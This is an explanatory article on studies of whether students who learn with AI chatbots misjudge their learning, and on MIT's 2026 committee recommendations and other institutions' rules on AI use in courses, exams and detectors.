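Asking people how much they liked a chatbot is a poor substitute for testing them. In *KnowSim* (2026), users took maths tests before and after talking to an AI assistant. They tended to give higher ratings to sessions in which they had learned less, with a correlation of −0.27 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. This relationship is fairly weak, and a person can enjoy a conversation without believing it taught them much.

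In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026) did ask people how much they felt they had learned. Participants encountered the same five facts about recycling or public transport in an essay, a chatbot conversation or a text-based game. People who played the game felt they had learned less than people who read the essay, but scored higher on a quiz 24 hours later. This resembles the Harvard result, in which the more demanding format also felt less instructive. But AI both wrote the essays and ran the game, so the comparison is between formats, not between learning with and without AI.

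### Experiments that found no illusion

The best experiment on this question so far found no sign that AI users overestimated their knowledge. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) studied 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. The researchers chose about half of the students at random, gave them a ChatGPT account and let them use any AI tool. Everyone then rated their knowledge from 0 to 10 and took a short test without AI. A week later they took a longer test, again without AI.

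| | Effect of AI access, same day | Effect of AI access, a week later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test score | +7.2 points out of 100 | +3.9 points out of 100 |
| Self-rated knowledge | −0.10 points out of 10 | +0.22 points out of 10 |

Neither difference in self-rated knowledge is statistically significant. Students with AI enjoyed the task more but did not feel that they knew more than other students, and if anything, they underestimated how much they knew.

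The learning gain is less certain than it looks in the table. Students with AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test, and leaving out those who admitted it cuts the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules a week later, but the gain by then was small enough that it could be due to chance. The conclusion about illusions requires only that AI users learned about as much as the others and rated themselves about the same, so it doesn't depend on a gain.

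After the second test, Contractor and Reyes also asked students to guess their scores. Those who had used AI guessed 37.2% on average and the others guessed 37.8%, while the true average was 51.2%. The low guesses are not surprising, because both groups had just worked through ten questions and could not answer many of them. A student who finishes a problem set with a chatbot has not had similar evidence of what they don't know.

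In *Designing Against Deskilling*, the fraction experiment that tested feedback on people's AI use, 704 adults did ten practice problems and then, before the test, predicted how many of its six new problems they would solve alone. People who had practiced without AI expected to solve about 3.0 and solved 3.9. People with ordinary AI access expected 3.2 and solved 3.7. The two groups underestimated themselves by 0.93 and 0.53 problems respectively, and the paper reports no significant difference in prediction accuracy across all five groups.

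These figures still offer weak evidence for what the MIT committee feared. The AI users expected slightly more than the other group and achieved slightly less. The two groups' errors differed by 0.4 of a problem, with a margin of error almost as large. AI may therefore have raised people's confidence relative to their ability. But because people underestimated themselves to begin with, the extra confidence would have made their estimates more accurate.

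The participants were less confident about their wrong answers than their right ones, which is another sign of good judgment. If you took one right and one wrong answer from the same person, the right one would have the higher confidence rating about 75% of the time for people who had practiced without AI and 70% for those with ordinary access to it. That difference could easily be due to chance.

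### When is an illusion most likely?

These results seem to conflict with the Turkish trial, in which pupils who used a plain chatbot learned less without noticing. The way people used AI may explain the difference. The Turkish pupils mostly asked for answers. At Middlebury, 61% of the students who used ChatGPT had it help them work, mainly by explaining concepts, and 9% used it only to do the work for them. That 9% is about six people, too few to show whether students who hand over their work misjudge how much they have learned. In the fraction experiment, fewer than 40% of people with ordinary AI access ever asked for a complete answer.

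Feedback may also affect how well people judge their learning. People using the fraction platform saw the correct solution after every practice problem and were told in advance that the test would be without AI. Those who had got four problems wrong therefore had good reason not to expect a perfect score. Students who outsource their homework get higher marks, which can suggest to them that they are learning more.

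AI can even help people judge their own understanding. *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension* (Klopukh, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Maryland, compared ways of studying a text. People judged how well they had understood the text more accurately after using one AI study tool than after re-reading or using a static ChatGPT study guide, though the tool did not raise their test scores. The static guide was also made by AI, so using AI does not by itself determine whether people misjudge their understanding.

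It seems likely, then, that students develop an illusion of learning when AI does the work and nothing shows them what they can't do. But researchers would have to vary both conditions in one experiment to be sure. They could give some students AI answers and others AI explanations, quiz half of each group along the way, and ask everyone to predict their score on a final unaided test.

### A survey of students' thinking habits

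Most illusions in these experiments would last only until the next test, but a student who stops checking their own understanding could have a more lasting problem. Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues looked at whether students were doing this in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, a survey of 299 STEM students at five North American universities.

The students reported how much they trusted generative AI, how routinely they used it, and three habits in their coursework: reflecting on what they understood, wanting to know why something works, and thinking critically about evidence and alternatives. Those who trusted AI and used it routinely reported these habits significantly less. The effect was stronger among students who were keen on technology, comfortable with risk or confident with computers. Previous experience with AI did not weaken the effect.

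Choudhuri and colleagues interpreted the pattern to mean that trust leads to routine use, which weakens the habits. They tested this with a statistical model that estimates the strength of each effect, assuming the effects run in the direction the researchers chose. We can't tell from the survey whether that direction is correct, because it recorded everything at one time.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose trust and use have a correlation of 0.5, and use and reflection have one of −0.4. If trust leads to use, use reduces reflection and nothing else connects them, the correlation between trust and reflection should be

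0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.2

The chain could also run in reverse, with students who seldom reflect using AI more and coming to trust it because they use it. The predicted correlation would still be −0.2, so a survey that found it would fit both accounts equally well, even though AI changes how students think only in the first.

Something else, such as a part-time job, could also affect all three. A job leaves a student less time to reflect on a lecture and more reason to let a chatbot do the reading. To separate these explanations, researchers could survey the same students every term and see which of the three changes first, or randomly restrict AI in some sections of a course.

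The answers also depend on how well students can observe their own thinking, which is the ability in doubt. A student who rarely checks their understanding may not notice that, while a reflective student may judge themselves more harshly. The survey is good evidence that heavy users describe themselves as less engaged, but it did not test their engagement or their learning.

### Why worried students can still misjudge their learning

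Ninety percent of MIT undergraduates were at least somewhat concerned about overreliance on AI, but that general concern doesn't show that they can tell how much they learned from a particular piece of work. A student can believe that chatbots weaken people's thinking and still overestimate how well they understood last night's problem set.

The Middlebury students showed both attitudes. When Contractor and Reyes asked how AI affects learning in college, 43% of the answers they analyzed mentioned students using it to shortcut the work. Yet students who had not been allowed AI thought it would have raised their own scores on the second test by 25.5 points, more than six times the measured effect of 3.9. They expected a smaller gain, 14.2 points, for other students. (Some may have imagined having AI during the test itself, which would make their guess more reasonable.)

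Students who were allowed to use AI guessed that it had raised their scores by 3.0 points, which is close to the measured effect. Studying with AI and then taking a test without it may have given them a more realistic view. Everyday use had apparently not given the other students the same view, although more than 80% of students at the college already used AI.

Experience with AI doesn't always correct people's judgment of its effects, even among professionals. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2025 study of experienced programmers who expected AI to make them 24% faster. Afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster, but they had been 19% slower. The programmers were judging their speed rather than their learning.

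Students can find out what they learned from a chatbot by closing it and trying a new problem. Changing how they use it may also help them, even if they never become good at judging how much they have learned. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, the feedback that raised people's test scores did not clearly improve how well they predicted those scores.

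## What MIT recommended and what other institutions did

MIT's committee thought students had to struggle in order to learn, and it designed most of its recommendations to keep them working through problems that a chatbot could solve for them. Whether a measure achieves this depends largely on when it takes effect. A supervised exam in December can show that a student copied their homework all term, but by then they have missed the practice. Having to explain each week's solution to a teaching assistant gives students a reason to understand it that week.

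The committee asked instructors to start by reviewing what each course is for. For example, it asked whether most students still need to write complex programs by hand. If they do, the instructor has to protect that practice; otherwise, students lose little by having AI write the code.

### A stated policy in every class

MIT's committee recommended that every class post a policy on generative AI in its syllabus, along with the reason for it. It proposed four options, which instructors can apply to a whole course or to single assignments:

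| Option | What the student does | Where the committee thinks it fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrestricted | May use any AI for any purpose | Courses that assess students mainly in class without AI, or projects too ambitious for current tools |
| Support only | May use AI to explain, brainstorm, edit or debug, but not to produce a substantial part of the solution | Courses built around independent problem solving |
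| Required | Must use AI in the way the instructor specifies | Assignments that teach AI-assisted programming or criticism of AI output |
| Prohibited | May not use AI at all | No examples given |

The committee rejected a single rule on AI use for all of MIT because it would be too strict for some courses and too lax for others. Using AI to write a poem defeats the purpose of a poetry seminar, while in some professions AI is already part of the job. In the student newspaper's survey, half of undergraduates also wanted instructors and departments to set the rules.

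The committee expected "support only" to suit many courses, but warned that it takes the most thought to specify. For example, students and instructors disagree about whether an AI-written outline counts as support. The more successful participants in the fraction and programming experiments used AI in a similar way, asking for hints and explanations rather than answers. But they chose to do so, and a rule can't make other students do the same.

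The committee wrote that policing AI use outside class is "essentially impossible", so a total ban risks both undetected violations and false accusations. The early trials of the programming experiment support this, because many participants used AI despite firm warnings not to. MIT students may be more likely to obey than paid volunteers because they have more to lose, but they also have more to gain from a good mark.

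The rationale is included because students are more likely to follow a rule they understand. The committee said that explaining how AI takes away practice is "more effective" than simply calling AI use cheating, but it cited no evidence. An explanation may also add little for students who already worry about relying on AI too much. In the fraction experiment on feedback, people asked for fewer answers when they received feedback about their own thinking, but a paragraph in a syllabus is much less personal.

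A stated policy alone therefore does little to get students to put in effort again or to detect when they don't. Its main benefit is that students who want to follow the rules know what they are.

The unrestricted option also raises a fairness problem. Some MIT students pay $200 a month or more for the best AI systems, while MIT's own platform, Parley, gives each person up to $30 of free credit a month. The committee said the best systems can finish substantial course projects overnight. If instructors allow unlimited AI use on graded projects, the grades will partly reflect what students could afford.

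### Exams, conversations and group work

MIT instructors have long used problem sets, essays and take-home exams both to give students practice and to assess them. Now that AI can do most of this work, many instructors are giving exams more weight or having students write and code during class.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose a student who does their own homework gets 85 on it and 80 in the exam, while a student who copies from a chatbot gets 98 and 65. If homework makes up a share *w* of the final mark, the copier comes out ahead when

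13*w* > 15(1 − *w*)

or when homework counts for more than about 54%. An instructor who cuts its share from 60% to 30% removes the advantage. But the cut also halves the reward for honest work. A student who raises their homework average from 85 to 95 gains six points on the final mark when homework counts for 60%, and only three when it counts for 30%.

MIT's committee warned that emphasizing exams gives students less reason to put effort into long, difficult problem sets, and that timed exams leave them little time to deliberate. It was also concerned that giving exams more weight would narrow what an MIT degree stands for, which it described as "difficult, independent, and thought-intensive problem solving".

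There is evidence that exams alone don't persuade students to practice. Pupils in the Chinese county that Strömberg and colleagues studied could use AI freely at home and sat closed-book exams every month, which is close to the committee's unrestricted option combined with AI-free assessment in class. Many seemed to have AI do their homework outright, and their exam scores fell. MIT students are older and may plan better, but having university places at stake was not enough to keep the Chinese pupils working. The exams did reveal the problem, which teachers could not have seen from homework marks alone.

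The committee preferred oral exams, portfolios of a whole semester's work, and homework that students later discuss in class. Conversations probably do the most to restore effort, because a student who copies an answer but has to explain it two days later must study it first, so copying saves less time. The only experimental evidence for this described so far is weak, and it comes from the chatbot that had people explain its answers back.

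A portfolio offers less protection unless the instructor also sees how the student made it, because AI can produce ten essays as easily as one. The committee suggested having students write early drafts by hand in class and show their progress at regular deadlines. Regular deadlines might also reduce the temptation to use AI, which students said was strongest when they were about to miss a deadline.

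Conversations take a lot of staff time. Talking to each of 300 students for 15 minutes takes 75 hours, and doing it for ten weekly assignments takes 750. The committee acknowledged that its proposals would need more teaching assistants and class time, and asked whether class sizes should be limited. Talking to a random fifth of the students each week would take 15 hours, and everyone would still have to be ready to explain their work.

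The committee also wanted every subject to include regular in-person work with other people, not counting sitting quietly in a lecture. Its examples include problem-solving sessions led by a teaching assistant, discussions with graded participation, and group projects with weekly check-ins. Students have to think for themselves while a session lasts, because they can't easily have AI do their part of a discussion. But they may not learn more this way. In the Harvard physics trial, students learned more from an AI tutor at home than from an active class with other students. The committee also had social reasons for its proposal, such as teaching students to take criticism and work with others, which a physics test does not measure.

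### AI detectors and limits on top grades

MIT's committee advised instructors not to rely on AI detectors, programs that estimate whether AI wrote a text. Some are reasonably accurate on text written entirely by AI, but they are unlikely to detect that a student used AI for an outline or one section. Students can also run their text through a "humanizer", software that removes the patterns that detectors check for.

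Detectors can also lead to false accusations. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest work and its errors are independent, a student who hands in ten honest assignments has nearly a 10% chance of being flagged at least once. The errors may not be independent, because detectors can mistake the writing of neurodivergent students and non-native English speakers for AI text, so the same students could face suspicion repeatedly. MIT's disciplinary committee does not accept a detector's result alone as sufficient evidence.

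A perfect detector would deter some students from copying, so they would put in more effort. If the detector is imperfect, students may find it easier to disguise the copying than to do the work.

The committee was also wary of "lockdown" browsers, which block other programs during an online exam. It called the current ones buggy, said they feel like surveillance, and preferred exams with a person in the room. It viewed software that records every version of a document more favorably. An essay that appears within minutes would look suspicious, although a patient student could type out a chatbot's essay slowly. Some students also find these records useful for seeing how their ideas developed.

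The committee opposed limiting the number of top grades because it thought a limit would increase the temptation to use AI. Harvard will cap A grades for undergraduates from fall 2027 in response to broader concerns about grade inflation, according to Higher Ed Dive.

The committee's argument is strongest for courses where AI can raise a student's mark. Without a cap on A grades, a student who earns 90 on their own work may get an A whatever their classmates do. With a cap like Harvard's, that student can lose the A to classmates who got 97 by copying from AI, and so has more reason to copy too. But in courses graded mainly on supervised exams, students have to learn more to outscore their classmates, so a cap could increase effort.

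The committee discussed abolishing grades as a thought experiment, reasoning that many of the incentives to cheat would disappear. Abolition would probably also remove some of the incentives to study. The committee didn't recommend it, but encouraged MIT to explore alternatives such as mastery-based assessment, in which students generally advance once they show they have learned the material.

### What was in force in autumn 2026

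Many of these changes need staff and money. The committee said MIT's Teaching and Learning Lab was already at capacity and that many instructors, especially in the largest classes, felt overworked. So it recommended four kinds of support:

- **A standing committee** to monitor AI's effects and coordinate policy.
- **AI leads** in each school, or possibly each department, to help adapt courses and rules locally.
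- **AI fellows and an implementation team**, made up of staff and students who would help instructors rebuild their courses.
- **A pilot fund** for teaching assistants, AI credits and summer work, which would also pay for courses that deliberately exclude AI.

The committee's charge allowed it only to make recommendations, and MIT did not make any of its proposals for classes compulsory in the fall. In a letter to instructors on 25 August, *AI use policy and resources for instructors*, the faculty chair offered the four-option menu to anyone who wished to use it. The letter also linked to an experimental tool by Eric Klopfer, a committee co-chair, that helps instructors choose a policy for each assignment and works with or without AI. MIT scheduled discussion sessions for 31 August and 2 September, a presentation to the faculty for 16 September and further forums during the semester.

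The first session was six days after the report came out, so instructors had time to add a paragraph to a syllabus but not to redesign a course. The rules for most MIT students in autumn 2026 therefore probably depended on their instructors as much as they had the year before.

MIT President Kornbluth wrote that the university was "aggressively developing" guidance and pilot funding, and that the most important work would be cultural. In an accompanying letter, the provost, chancellor and faculty chair promised news of "new structures and resources" within weeks. Some of the support may come through the MIT AI Community Hub, of which Klopfer is a faculty director. *Education and Research*, the Hub's page on teaching, lists policy templates, seminars for sharing methods, and seed support for instructors who revise their courses. But the page describes what the Hub "will support", not what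 it has done. It is unclear whether MIT has since set up the standing committee or appointed any AI leads.

MIT's procedures could also slow the changes. Instructors told the committee that getting approval for even small changes to curriculum requirements was burdensome. On the day of the release, Higher Ed Dive quoted the report as calling for changes without "fixed, multi-committee, year-long review processes". That phrase is missing from the version on MIT's website, dated 13 August, in which the committee asks for "efficient pathways" and thorough evaluation of the results. MIT seems to have revised the passage.

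The committee recommended measuring progress by tracking AI use, campus engagement, student satisfaction and feedback from graduates, but none of these shows how much students have learned. In its conclusion, the committee called for a deeper scientific understanding of AI's effect on learning, which the pilot fund could help provide. For example, MIT could fund weekly conversations about homework in a randomly chosen half of a large course's sections, then compare the two groups' marks on the same supervised exam.

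### Requirements and bans elsewhere

Other institutions have made firmer choices than MIT. The New York Times story that spread the phrase "cognitive surrender" was partly about these differences, and most of the rules below come from 정's summary of it. The Ohio State rule comes from the AI-generated summary in The Straits Times, and the rule for Chicago's law school comes from 凤凰网. These are one-line descriptions, and the full rules may contain important exceptions.

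| Institution | Reported approach |
| --- | --- |
| Ohio State University | Requires AI fluency in every major |
| Harvard University | Is expanding teaching that uses AI |
| University of Chicago | Bans AI in some required courses |
| University of Chicago Law School | Bans phones, tablets and laptops in first-year courses |
| Berkeley Law | Bans AI for tasks such as planning and drafting graded work |
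| New York City schools | Sharply limit AI from kindergarten to eighth grade |
| Los Angeles schools | Effectively ban pupils from using chatbots |

**Ohio State's requirement** changes what students have to learn but doesn't by itself protect the effort they put into everything else. In the third Wharton experiment, people who received rewards and immediate feedback became better at rejecting a chatbot's wrong answers, so a course that gave students this kind of practice might reduce cognitive surrender. But students would still need some knowledge of a subject, such as chemistry, to spot a chatbot's mistakes in it.

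Experience with AI doesn't necessarily teach people to use it well, either. In the Chinese county, a larger share of longer-term AI users than of newer ones seemed to have it do their homework. A fluency course would have to teach students when not to use AI, as MIT's committee also recommended. Anita Sarma, a professor at Oregon State University, told the Times that students will end up using AI and that the question is how to teach them to use it responsibly, according to 정. Wendy Hensel, the president of the University of Hawaii, similarly argued that the answer to AI can't simply be "no", 凤凰网 reported.

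**Chicago's device ban** is much easier to enforce than a ban on AI because an instructor can see a laptop. It directly restores effort in the classroom, where students have to follow an argument and answer questions without help, but they can still ask a chatbot to summarize the reading the night before. The focus on first-year students makes sense because they are still building the skills they will need to check AI's work. MIT's committee made a similar distinction between first-year students and doctoral candidates who know their field well.

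**Berkeley Law's ban** covers work that students can do at home, so it faces the enforcement problem the committee described. As reported, it applies to graded work and targets the stages when students decide what to argue and how. Students who obey it will do that thinking themselves. Its effect on the others depends on whether the school can catch them, which is harder when they ask AI for ideas than when they paste in whole paragraphs.

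New York and Los Angeles can control what pupils do on school computers, but have much less control over how they do homework. New York's limits end just before the age at which American pupils' habits seem to have changed most. On the maths platform ALEKS, the time pupils spent on word problems fell far more in high school than in middle school. There is still a case for protecting younger children, who are learning basic skills and may form lasting habits. In China, pupils in grades 7 to 9 lost more than older ones did. But if a city is mainly concerned about pupils outsourcing homework to AI, it should probably focus at least as much on its high schools as on younger grades.

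These policies do not yet seem to have any published results, and several are less than a year old. Researchers could measure the effect of New York's age limit by comparing how eighth graders' and ninth graders' marks on supervised tests change after the policy begins. This is the difference-in-differences method that the Chinese study used. The best evidence on supervision comes from the ALEKS placement tests, where students began to rush word problems at home but not at a test center. So close supervision does stop students from handing over their work to AI, at least while it lasts, but a written rule alone may not.

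### Reactions to the report

Elise Cutts, a science writer and MIT graduate, recommended the report but noted that the committee had been asked for an AI policy and had not produced one. *Five takeaways from the MIT report on AI in higher ed* (Cutts, 2026) describes the result as "something more like" a manifesto on what universities are for. When MIT's leaders released the report, they wrote that the committee had fulfilled its charge. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a policy. The committee wrote four policies but let instructors choose among them or choose none.

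People who want universities to act quickly may find this too cautious. LernerPython's *MIT just called for an educational revolution* (2026), by a programming instructor who welcomed the report, predicts that universities will take years to decide what to do because they are bureaucratic and answer to donors, parents and governments. The instructor can try something new in a course and drop it if it fails. The MIT committee wrote that uncertainty "can't be an excuse for inaction" and that some changes should happen immediately, but also that corrections, perhaps major ones, would be inevitable. That is a good argument for trying many things on a small scale before imposing one on everybody.

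The opposite objection is that MIT allows too much. The stricter rules in Chicago, Berkeley and Los Angeles imply this view, though they were not adopted in response to MIT. Roberto Serrano, an economist at Brown University, expressed the same alarm more bluntly, telling Carapezza that "we cannot choose to become idiots". A critic could point out that the committee offered instructors an option that permits every use of AI, even though it believed many uses deprive students of the chance to learn.

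Instructors remain free to ban AI, but the committee's reasoning suggests that a ban they can't enforce may hurt honest students while changing little for the rest. The committee's stated goal was "not to shield students from AI" but to help them become people who can think critically and act with initiative. The enforcement argument is convincing for homework but less so for first-year classes and supervised work, where a ban is practical and students most need the practice. The committee supported AI-free spaces and exams, but it could have recommended them as the default in introductory courses.

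In *AI and Education* (Downes, 2026), the Canadian education blogger Stephen Downes called the recommendations the right ones, but also saw them as a way for MIT to maintain its "exclusivity" as learning becomes easier to get elsewhere. On this reading, MIT emphasizes labs, campus life and personal contact because it can still sell those. Downes added, "I don't think we need an MIT to do this."

The committee openly favored residential education, arguing that students learn judgment, persistence and how to work with others by living and working together, and that AI can't replace this. The argument may be right, but a residential university has an obvious interest in making it, and the committee had little more than anecdotes to show that AI was weakening campus life.

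Much of the advice would also work at a commuter college, where an instructor can state an AI policy, ask students to explain their homework and set deadlines for drafts. CEM's *Learning Beyond the Machine* (2026), a sympathetic response from the Philippines, treats the report as relevant to educators in general and argues that the deeper purposes of education should guide the use of AI. The proposals for more lab space, smaller classes and undergraduate research depend most on MIT's wealth. Most colleges would struggle to pay for enough teaching assistants to talk to every student regularly, and an online university would have to hold those conversations by video, where it is harder to tell whether a student has a chatbot open.
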